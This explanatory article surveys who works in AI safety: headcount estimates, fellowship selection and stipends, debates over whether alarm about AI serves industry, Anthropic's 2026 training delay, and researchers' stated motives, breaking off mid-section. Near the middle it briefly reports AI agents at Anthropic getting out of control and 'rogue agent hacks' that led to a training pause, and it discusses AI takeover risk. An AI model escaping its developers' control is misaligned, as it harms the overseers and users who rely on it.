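# Career paths and motivations of researchers in AI safety

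## Who works on AI safety and how they get there

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it deals with ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The most disputed part concerns catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The most extreme of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several thousand people at most work full-time on these dangers, for AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, mostly in the United States and Britain.

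Observers disagree about why researchers work on AI safety. Some think the researchers are acting on what they believe. Others think that raising alarm about AI brings money and status to the people who do it, and also serves the industry's interests. Still others accept that the belief is sincere but think that friends and employers have shaped it. How well each explanation fits depends on who the researchers are, when they entered the field, and what they could expect to gain at the time.

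### What counts as an AI safety researcher

An AI safety researcher is someone whose main job is research or policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. Nobody can tell from a staff page what someone's work is aimed at, so people who count the field go by employer or research topic instead, and the two methods give different results.

Some academics study robustness, for instance whether an image classifier still recognises a stop sign after someone has stuck tape on it. Computer scientists worked on this before most of them had heard of existential risk, and the results may one day help to control an advanced AI system. A count of safety researchers by topic would include these academics, but a count by employer would miss them because they work in computer science departments.

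The employer's label is misleading for a lab engineer who trains models to refuse requests for bomb recipes. The company classifies the job as safety, but a model that refuses reliably is also one it can sell, so someone counting strictly might call the job product work.

Broad research centres also make AI safety researchers harder to count, because only some of their staff work on the subject. One headcount includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The centre also covers AI ethics and the humanities, and one of its researchers guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of very advanced systems.

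### How many there are

People in the field tend to quote Stephen McAleese's September 2025 estimate of about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full-time work or the equivalent in part-time work. For 2022, he had estimated 300 and 100 FTEs, respectively.

He searched for organisations, partly with Google's AI research tool, and found about 70 technical and just under 50 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety. The guesses are rough. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

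McAleese estimated growth at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates are less reliable than the totals, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. His model therefore counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded. This overstates the early totals and so understates later growth. One researcher remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, whereas McAleese's model gives about 50. The rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies growth of 40% a year, but some of that comes from organisations he had missed in his earlier count.

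Most objections to the totals suggest an undercount. McAleese counted the staff of AI safety organisations, so he left out academics who do the same work under another name. Members of academic groups on his list also thought his counts were too low. For example, he listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of its researchers put the technical staff at about 18. The list includes around 45 people from China, and a critic named Chinese institutes that it omits even though they call their work AI safety. Another reader noticed that each revision added people who must already have been in the field for years. Projecting that pattern forward suggested that the technical figure was too low by half or more.

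Estimates diverge most for the labs. In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published her own count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she found roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese had put OpenAI's total at 25, including both technical and governance staff. OpenAI surely did not increase its safety staff eightfold in six months, so the two counts must have covered different jobs. Mentat points out that the column's figure comes without a definition of a safety role, which could include alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), attempts to break models before release, content moderation or policy.

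This also matters for the dispute about motives, because it leaves the share of the field that draws a lab salary uncertain by a factor of two or three. By McAleese's figures, about one safety worker in ten works at one of these frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Replacing his lab figures with Olson's 373 raises the share above one in four.

Wider definitions give larger totals. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page that otherwise relies on McAleese, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours speaks of "several thousand people" when researchers at major labs and in academia are included. Concern about AI also extends beyond people who work on safety. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese write-up of a Business Insider article, reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that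 AI might be advancing faster than people could control it. If Olson's tally is roughly right, most of the signatories had jobs outside safety.

A comparable recount for 2026 is hard to find, and a review of the field's hiring literature that April listed a reliable headcount among the things still missing. At McAleese's growth rates, his total would reach about 1,400 by September 2026. Employers have grown at very different speeds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what new models can do, went from 31 people on his list to 35 in August 2026. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, said in a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. A reasonable estimate is that between 1,400 and a few thousand people work on AI safety, depending mostly on how the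 field is defined.

### When they arrived, and what they could expect

The field of AI safety was tiny for its first decade and a half. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others started what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their staff worked mainly on theory because no AI system was capable enough to experiment on. MIRI relied on donations, and most AI researchers ignored it. Bostrom's group had Oxford's name and academic pay. No company had AI safety jobs in 2005, so people who joined either group then had no lab salary to aim for.

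Around 2015, two new groups entered the field, effective altruists and machine-learning researchers. Effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, had begun to treat AI as a leading cause, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave them an argument to work from. For machine-learning researchers, OpenAI started in December 2015 with safety in its founding statement, and in 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Technically gifted people could now hope to earn high salaries. OpenAI's 2016 tax filing, made public in 2018, showed pay of about $1.9 million for its research director. Prestige was slower to come. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, had likened worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

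The large inflow began around 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the next year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments began to open safety institutes. Nearly two-thirds of the technical organisations on McAleese's list were founded in 2022 or later. MATS began with a pilot of about five people, including Kidd, and had 446 alumni by January 2026. These entrants could see what the work might pay. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that a couple of years earlier, a new hire at a frontier lab could expect about $370,000.

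How much a researcher's career reveals about their motives therefore depends on when they joined the field. Money is unlikely to explain why someone joined MIRI in 2005, but it could easily explain why someone joined a lab's safety team in 2025, even if the real reason was different. Most people now in the field joined recently, so the stories that both admirers and critics like to tell about the founders describe a small, atypical minority. A founder's reasons for joining may also differ from their reasons for staying twenty years later, when the same expertise has become valuable.

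### Routes in, and employers

A doctorate in machine learning is the conventional route into AI safety research. Kidd recommends it to many people because applicants who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better there. Software engineers can take a shorter path through ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains them for safety research in four to five weeks and covers their travel, lodging and meals. Fellows at ERA, a Cambridge programme, have mixed backgrounds. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a former Google engineer who had worked on compliance systems and a theoretical physicist who had spent ten years as an investigative reporter in places such as Venezuela and Iraq.

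The routes into policy work are different. Some jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most are based in Washington or Brussels. Between 15 and 20 fellowships prepare people for this work and, by a rough estimate, produce a few hundred graduates a year. MATS (2026) also looks for policy professionals, particularly those who know national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations or nuclear policy.

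Some people enter the field by writing online. Much of the early theory appeared on the websites LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where people without a job or degree in the subject could become known by arguing well. McAleese lists Steven Byrnes, a physicist who published much of his work on brain-like AI in forum posts, as a one-person organisation. This route still exists, but employers now want more than good posts. Kidd advises applicants to have a finished piece of research, technical skill and a reference from someone employers trust.

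People on all these routes increasingly also do a fellowship, a programme that pays newcomers to do research under a mentor for some months. People often do several. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher who already had a doctorate in alignment and had done both MATS and LASR Labs, a London programme. A study that traced alumni found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote programme, and another 13 who had moved directly between the Centre for the Governance of AI and ERA.

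Most people in the field work outside the frontier labs, according to McAleese's figures, though the labs are the best-known employers. About 135 people work for government bodies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. University groups typically have 5 to 15 people under one professor. Nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research have from about ten people to a few dozen, and a growing number of start-ups sell interpretability tools (ways of seeing what goes on inside a model) or security testing. Pay varies greatly between employers. Kidd said safety staff at the labs earn the same as other employees there, while nonprofits have no shares to offer.

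### How hard it is to get a fellowship

MATS has published unusually detailed data on its selection process. In summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for about 120 places. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model screened out the clearly unqualified, leaving 1,991. Language models then graded the remaining applications, which cut the pool to 804 across all tracks. In the main track, empirical research, the grade was based 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. The remaining applicants chose mentors to apply to, the mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all who had applied.

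That formula has no separate term for motivation, though mentors may consider it later, in interviews. The step that removes the most applicants selects for skill, so a place at MATS is good evidence that someone can do research but weak evidence of why they want to.

An acceptance rate of 5.7% is higher than the April 2026 hiring review found at many technical fellowships, which it put below 3%, but it falls within the 3–10% that Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, relays for selective full-time programmes. Larkin also gives about 20% for part-time remote programmes and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications. "Below 3%" therefore fits Anthropic's fellowship and some others, but not the largest programme. The rate also depends on which applicants are counted. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that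 in summer 2025 MATS took 4.3% of those who filled in its first form and about 7% of those who finished every stage. In summer 2022, its first round of open applications, it took 33%.

Rates like these overstate the odds against any one person, since keen applicants try several programmes and return after a rejection. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, 26% of the summer 2026 pool, had applied before. MATS advertises an application of one to two hours, which must mean the first form, but yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors, and got no offer. Persistence of this kind shows that people badly want to get in, but not whether fear of catastrophe or ambition drives them, because a rare and well-regarded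 place attracts people with either motive.

Once inside, fellows live on stipends that vary more than threefold. The Anthropic figures come from *anthropic fellows program 2026*.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Roughly, per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $16,700 | *anthropic fellows program 2026* |
| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $8,400 | Larkin |
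| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | £5,000 | Larkin |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $5,000 | MATS |

Most fellowships also pay for computing time. MATS now offers a salaried residency for independent researchers, with up to 30 places paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year. A fellowship offering $5,000 a month and free housing is a raise for a doctoral student but a steep pay cut for a Google engineer.

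The hiring review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships in 2026, more than McAleese's count of the entire field. If the field has 1,100 people and grows by a quarter each year, it adds about 275 posts, or one for every eight graduates. The true ratio must be better for graduates, because some people finish two fellowships in a year, departures open further posts and the headcount is probably too low. MATS also reports much better results for its own alumni. Still, the gap seems to be widening. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, against about 25% for the field.

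Employers nevertheless complain of a shortage. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, says that her organisation can raise the money it needs but cannot find the people, 金融界 reported. The shortage is of senior researchers. Kidd says that fast-growing teams have too few managers (he mentioned one person at Anthropic with 18 direct reports), so they want recruits who need little supervision and can soon supervise others. A fellowship of ten or twelve weeks seldom produces such a person. Newcomers thus compete hard for few openings and depend heavily on mentors and funders who can vouch for them.

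### Education, age, sex and country

Most information about people entering AI safety comes from MATS, which may not be representative of the field. Kidd gave the median age of its fellows as 27, with a range from 18 to the late fifties. About 20% had not finished a bachelor's degree and 15% already had a doctorate.

MATS applicants became better qualified between the sixth and ninth cohorts. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. These levels probably include degrees in progress, which would explain why so few applicants are listed as having no college education. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in the summer 2026 cohort, but the shares listed for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers are a more likely cause than a real fall in doctoral-level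 applicants.

Little has been published about the sex of AI safety researchers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports a modest rise in the share of women and non-binary applicants, and success rates that often differ by only one to three percentage points between the sexes within a cohort.

Neither comparison covers nationality, and programme locations give only a hint of it at best. The main programmes meet in Berkeley, London and Cambridge. MATS sponsors visas and takes a few exceptional people remotely, but it prefers fellows to come in person. The evidence about the field's motives therefore comes disproportionately from people who were able and willing to move to California or England.

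## The case that alarm about AI serves money, status and industry

People who think alarm about AI is self-serving usually have executives in mind. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk alongside Hinton and Bengio, then kept building AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor who counted some of the signers as friends and mentors, wrote in Undark that year that it was "fair to ask why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He thought most of the signers were sincere, but also that their industry would benefit if the public worried about extinction.

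Executives and researchers stand to gain different things. An executive gains if revenue or the share price rises, or if lawmakers write rules that suit the company. A safety researcher gains mainly a job, a grant or a reputation, though lab staff who receive shares also profit when the company does. So criticism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has little bearing on a MATS fellow living on $5,000 a month.

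### Danger as advertising

Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, a Bloomberg column from April. On this account, when a company warns that its product might end civilisation, customers conclude that anything so dangerous must be very capable, and they buy it for fear that competitors will get it first. Investors and job applicants reason the same way.

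Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against tech companies, used Altman as her main example of "panic marketing" in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in spring 2023. She borrowed the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who accused Facebook of swinging elections were helping it sell advertising, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Calo extended the argument to governments, which may decide that China must not get such a powerful technology first.

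Most leaders of the largest technology companies have not called AI an existential risk, though they would have reason to if alarm helped sell it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from December 2024, looked at the nine technology firms then among the world's ten most valuable companies and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of one who had explicitly done so. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Two smaller developers, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, have not advertised danger either.

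Critics can answer that these companies sell different things. A firm with an established business wants AI to look ordinary and safe, while a start-up with one product needs people to think it is extraordinary. Meta was giving its models away, and talk of danger could have led governments to stop it. One of Obsolete's readers pointed out that OpenAI wanted limits on the open release of models above a certain threshold, which would have hampered its rivals. This answer defends the marketing claim, but only for a few labs at one stage of their growth.

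OpenAI's record fits the smaller claim fairly well. In February 2015, nearly a year before the company was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Obsolete attributes the change to investors, lawyers and regulators, who all prefer a reassuring chief executive. Olson says extinction is now "passé" as a slogan, and that Altman and his peers talk about AI as a job killer instead. That may be better advertising, since employers who expect AI to do office work have a direct reason to buy it. On either account, Altman's public statements changed with the needs of his business, so they are poor evidence of what he believes.

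Anthropic's tone has changed in a different way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long, optimistic essay about AI's benefits in October 2024. By September 2026, when the company was about to sell shares to the public, he was urging the whole industry to slow down.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also writing about dangerous AI before any frontier lab existed. Marketing could explain why a company repeats their warnings, but not why anyone believed them before there was anything to sell.

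### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November 2026 (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

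Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A rise is what we would expect if danger sells, but we can't identify the cause from one morning's trading, because investors had other news to react to. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Amodei also said that no security incident lay behind the delay, which may have reassured investors. The price was already unsteady, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that it had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before.

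The timing is evidence against the marketing claim, because a company that expected investors to pay more for a dangerous product would have announced the delay before selling them $81 billion of shares.

A more plausible commercial motive is Anthropic's reputation among people who worry about AI, who matter to the company partly because it hires from among them. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. In the essay announcing the delay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes responded similarly. By his account, caution helps the company compete, whereas Olson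 claims that the danger itself attracts buyers.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is evidence of sincerity only if the company gave something up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence held off until 2040 (Axios, 2026, *First look*), so he was already likely to find six weeks too short.

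Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days measures the benefit to safety, whereas Amodei's six weeks is closer to the commercial effect, the time Anthropic may have to wait for its next product while rivals sell theirs. A delay can be expensive and do almost nothing for safety. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks' progress in this one, since its researchers kept working, but nobody outside the company has put a figure on the lost revenue.

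Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to develop better ones. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would do more than the training delay, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the same wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), who thinks AI development should stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless.

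The staff transfers are harder to explain as publicity. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people can't build models while they do other work. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe it was. Both accounts come from Amodei, but a false claim about 100 transfers would be hard to sustain because Anthropic's own staff could tell it was false.

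Even a costly decision by Anthropic would be better evidence of its leaders' motives than of its researchers' motives. An engineer whom the company moved from pretraining to alignment in November now counts as a safety researcher but may not have chosen to become one.

### Distant risks and present harms

AI companies talk about catastrophes that have not happened so that the harms already happening will look small, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril describes this as the reverse of what American cigarette executives did in December 1953, when they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to damaging research by asking for more research.

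Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the law were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, then praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

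On this view, the companies gain time and money. Calo wrote that correcting biased and error-prone systems takes staff and other resources, which shareholders dislike. He expected a campaign against extinction to cost far less, since it would consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and some donations to computer science labs. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged the public and regulators not to "fall for this maneuver".

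Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary readers from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe, others headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group no headlines. Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

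This is good evidence about readers who have just seen five headlines. It has less bearing on the critics' main concern, which is how officials and funders use limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

Legislators' actions give the distraction claim only weak support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They found the claim largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Von der Leyen's change of course doesn't settle the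 matter either, because companies could have persuaded her to soften the Act on grounds of cost.

The claim also depends on the danger being distant. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that strategic misbehaviour by AI systems had not yet appeared, and quoted Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI was already killing people through unemployment and surveillance. That contrast is harder to draw now, because a regulator who investigates misbehaviour by AI agents is dealing with a present harm. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in summer 2026 after incidents in which its AI agents got out of control, and was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

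### Rules that favour large firms

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. In this case, frightened lawmakers would require tests and audits that a large lab can easily afford and a start-up can't, leaving the large lab with fewer competitors. Sacks, who was also a venture capitalist and so had interests of his own, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

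Other critics fear that alarm about AI will lead to too little regulation. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that doomsday stories push lawmakers into passing laws that free rich men from oversight. Sacks complained of too much regulation, so evidence for one claim often counts against the other.

Most large AI companies have behaved as if warnings bring restrictions they don't want. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. According to a book that Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Anthropic also lost friends in government because of its warnings. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described Sacks's attack as the result of months of growing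 frustration. None of this rules out regulatory capture, since a company may put up with a hostile official for the sake of a favourable law.

The content of the proposed laws is better evidence than the tone of the warnings. In November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, inspectors inside the labs, and government power to block dangerous models. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Those last two positions are hard to reconcile with Bode's theory, and the proposals fit Sacks's better. Start-ups that build products on someone else's model would escape most of these requirements, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would face them all. Anthropic would too, but it has just raised $81 billion, which could help it pay for compliance.

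Critics made the same charge against the lab employees' open letter of July 2026, which called for an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed accusations of regulatory capture and virtue signalling among the quick responses. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* noted that the signatories included OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as well as Amodei. An ordinary employee would profit from regulatory capture only through company shares. The charge of virtue signalling is more relevant to such a person because it concerns standing among colleagues.

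### Grants, jobs and standing

Weiss-Blatt thought better of Altman, who at least had products to advertise, than of the people she accused of "Panic-as-a-Business". Her examples were Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. She wrote that for such people "AI panic is their product, their main career, and their source of income". On this view, they describe a catastrophe, present themselves as among the few who can prevent it, and ask for support. Donors pay for institutes, the institutes hire people who share the fear, and those people produce more warnings.

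Her best evidence concerns the Future of Life Institute. She reported in Techdirt that a $10 million donation from Musk launched it in 2015, and that his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon before he made the donation. An institute that depends so heavily on one donor who fears AI would risk losing much of its funding if it concluded that there was little to fear.

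That shows an incentive, but it is weak evidence of a researcher's motives. Weiss-Blatt gives no example of someone who became alarmed in order to win a grant. Harris and Yudkowsky are public campaigners, whereas most people on McAleese's list do research that few outsiders read. Most experts also earn their living from the problem they study. Cancer researchers would lose funding if cancer disappeared, but people don't conclude from this that the disease is exaggerated.

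The incentive may matter more for people who joined the field recently, since showing concern may now help them earn a lab salary and the respect of people they admire. Calo wrote in 2023 that treating AI as an existential threat raises the standing of the people closest to it, and those people include the researchers.

### What this view predicts about careers

If researchers work on AI safety mainly for money, they would enter the field when its pay rises and go to the employers that pay most. The inflow since 2022 is only weak evidence of this, because ChatGPT made AI look more dangerous while also pushing up salaries. Departures are more informative. Self-interested researchers would leave when safety pay falls, or move to capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful) whenever it offers better terms.

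People who want status are harder to identify this way, because they might accept a lower salary to work at an admired nonprofit. They would lose interest only if the cause went out of fashion.

Both kinds of self-interest should also keep people quiet when speaking out could hurt them. If so, lab employees waiting for shares would keep their doubts about the company to themselves until the shares arrive, and nonprofit researchers would be just as careful about criticising a donor who pays for most of their work.

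## The case that researchers act on what they believe

Researchers who explain why they work on AI safety often say that AI could cause a catastrophe, that few people are trying to prevent one, and that one more person could help. 80,000 Hours has made this argument to people choosing careers for about ten years. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd said in a 2026 interview for the organization that choosing a career is the most important decision a person makes, especially for their effect on the world. Someone who accepts these claims has a reason to work on AI safety that is unrelated to pay.

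### Why one more person might matter

Work to prevent an AI catastrophe can be worthwhile even if the catastrophe is unlikely, according to *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the danger that AI systems take power from people. Even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who criticize the usual arguments for this danger, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. If a plane had a 1% chance of crashing, its passengers would want someone to work on making it safer.

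AI safety is also a small field. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. A newcomer to AI safety therefore adds more to the total effort than a newcomer to conservation would. But MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so a fellow adds only the difference between their own work and that of the person who would otherwise have had the place.

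The last step, that one person can make a difference, is the hardest to check. Todd claims only that people could raise the chances of getting through the arrival of advanced AI "at least a little bit", as he told the writer Jay Michaelson. That could be enough, because with about eight billion people at risk, a career that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and a researcher who means well might achieve nothing or make things worse.

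The same calculation shows that fear for oneself is a poor reason to choose this career. For the researcher personally, a one-in-a-million risk is roughly the risk of dying on a 250-mile drive. Someone who believed in the danger but cared only about their own survival would take the best-paid job they could find and let other people work on the problem. So belief in the danger explains a career in AI safety only if the researcher also cares about other people or likes the work.

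### What researchers say moved them

Joe Carlsmith gives an unusually full account of his motives in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). A philosopher by training, he joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, on a team that investigated whether the organization's beliefs about AI were right. He came to think that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model, Claude, should behave, because he thought this might be the most useful thing he could do.

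He also enjoyed working at Open Philanthropy, which gave him a better version of the philosophical career he had wanted as a graduate student, and he admired his colleagues. He remembered a dinner where staff who made health grants discussed a decision, knowing that children's lives depended on it. When a reader objected to his taking shares in Anthropic, he replied that he might donate the money but also wanted security, freedom to choose later work, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he gave weight to both the altruistic and the personal reasons.

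Thomas Larsen joined MATS in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, because he liked maths. He had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. After the fellowship he worked at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now at the AI Futures Project. His interest in maths could explain how he started but not why he left research for advocacy.

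Naci Cankaya, a physicist at MIRI, works on ways to verify that countries are keeping to agreements about AI. He called the field's task "stupidly ambitious, and infinitely important" and praised the camaraderie among the people doing it. MATS published his comments and Larsen's to attract applicants, so we should expect them to be enthusiastic, and MATS would be unlikely to choose a testimonial from a fellow who had come for the money. Larsen's admission that he began because he liked maths is more believable than the praise, since it does little to advertise him or the programme.

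Some researchers also have reason to fear for their own lives. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2022 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. An American in their late twenties has perhaps a 1 or 2% chance of dying from any other cause in that time. If Hubinger is right, AI is by far the greatest threat to his younger colleagues. They might find it unbearable to work on anything else, even though one person's work hardly changes their own odds of survival.

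Other researchers think mostly of future generations, whose numbers make extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Carlsmith cares a lot about them too, but his case for caution doesn't depend on any duty to them. He thinks that even an entirely selfish person should probably want superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive a few years later, so that researchers have time to make it safe.

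A researcher can sincerely believe what they say about the danger and still enjoy the work and want to be paid. We learn more by asking whether they would quit if they became convinced that AI was safe than by asking whether they are sincere. Those who would quit are acting on belief, however much they like their colleagues, while those who would stay are there for something else, though they may believe in the danger too. Motives can also differ between decisions in the same career. Someone might enter the field because they fear catastrophe, then choose an employer because of friends or salary.

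### Working for the companies that build it

If you believe AI could kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is not to help build it. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observed that many leading AI developers publish essays and sign letters asking to be slowed down, then go back to building more powerful AI as fast as they can.

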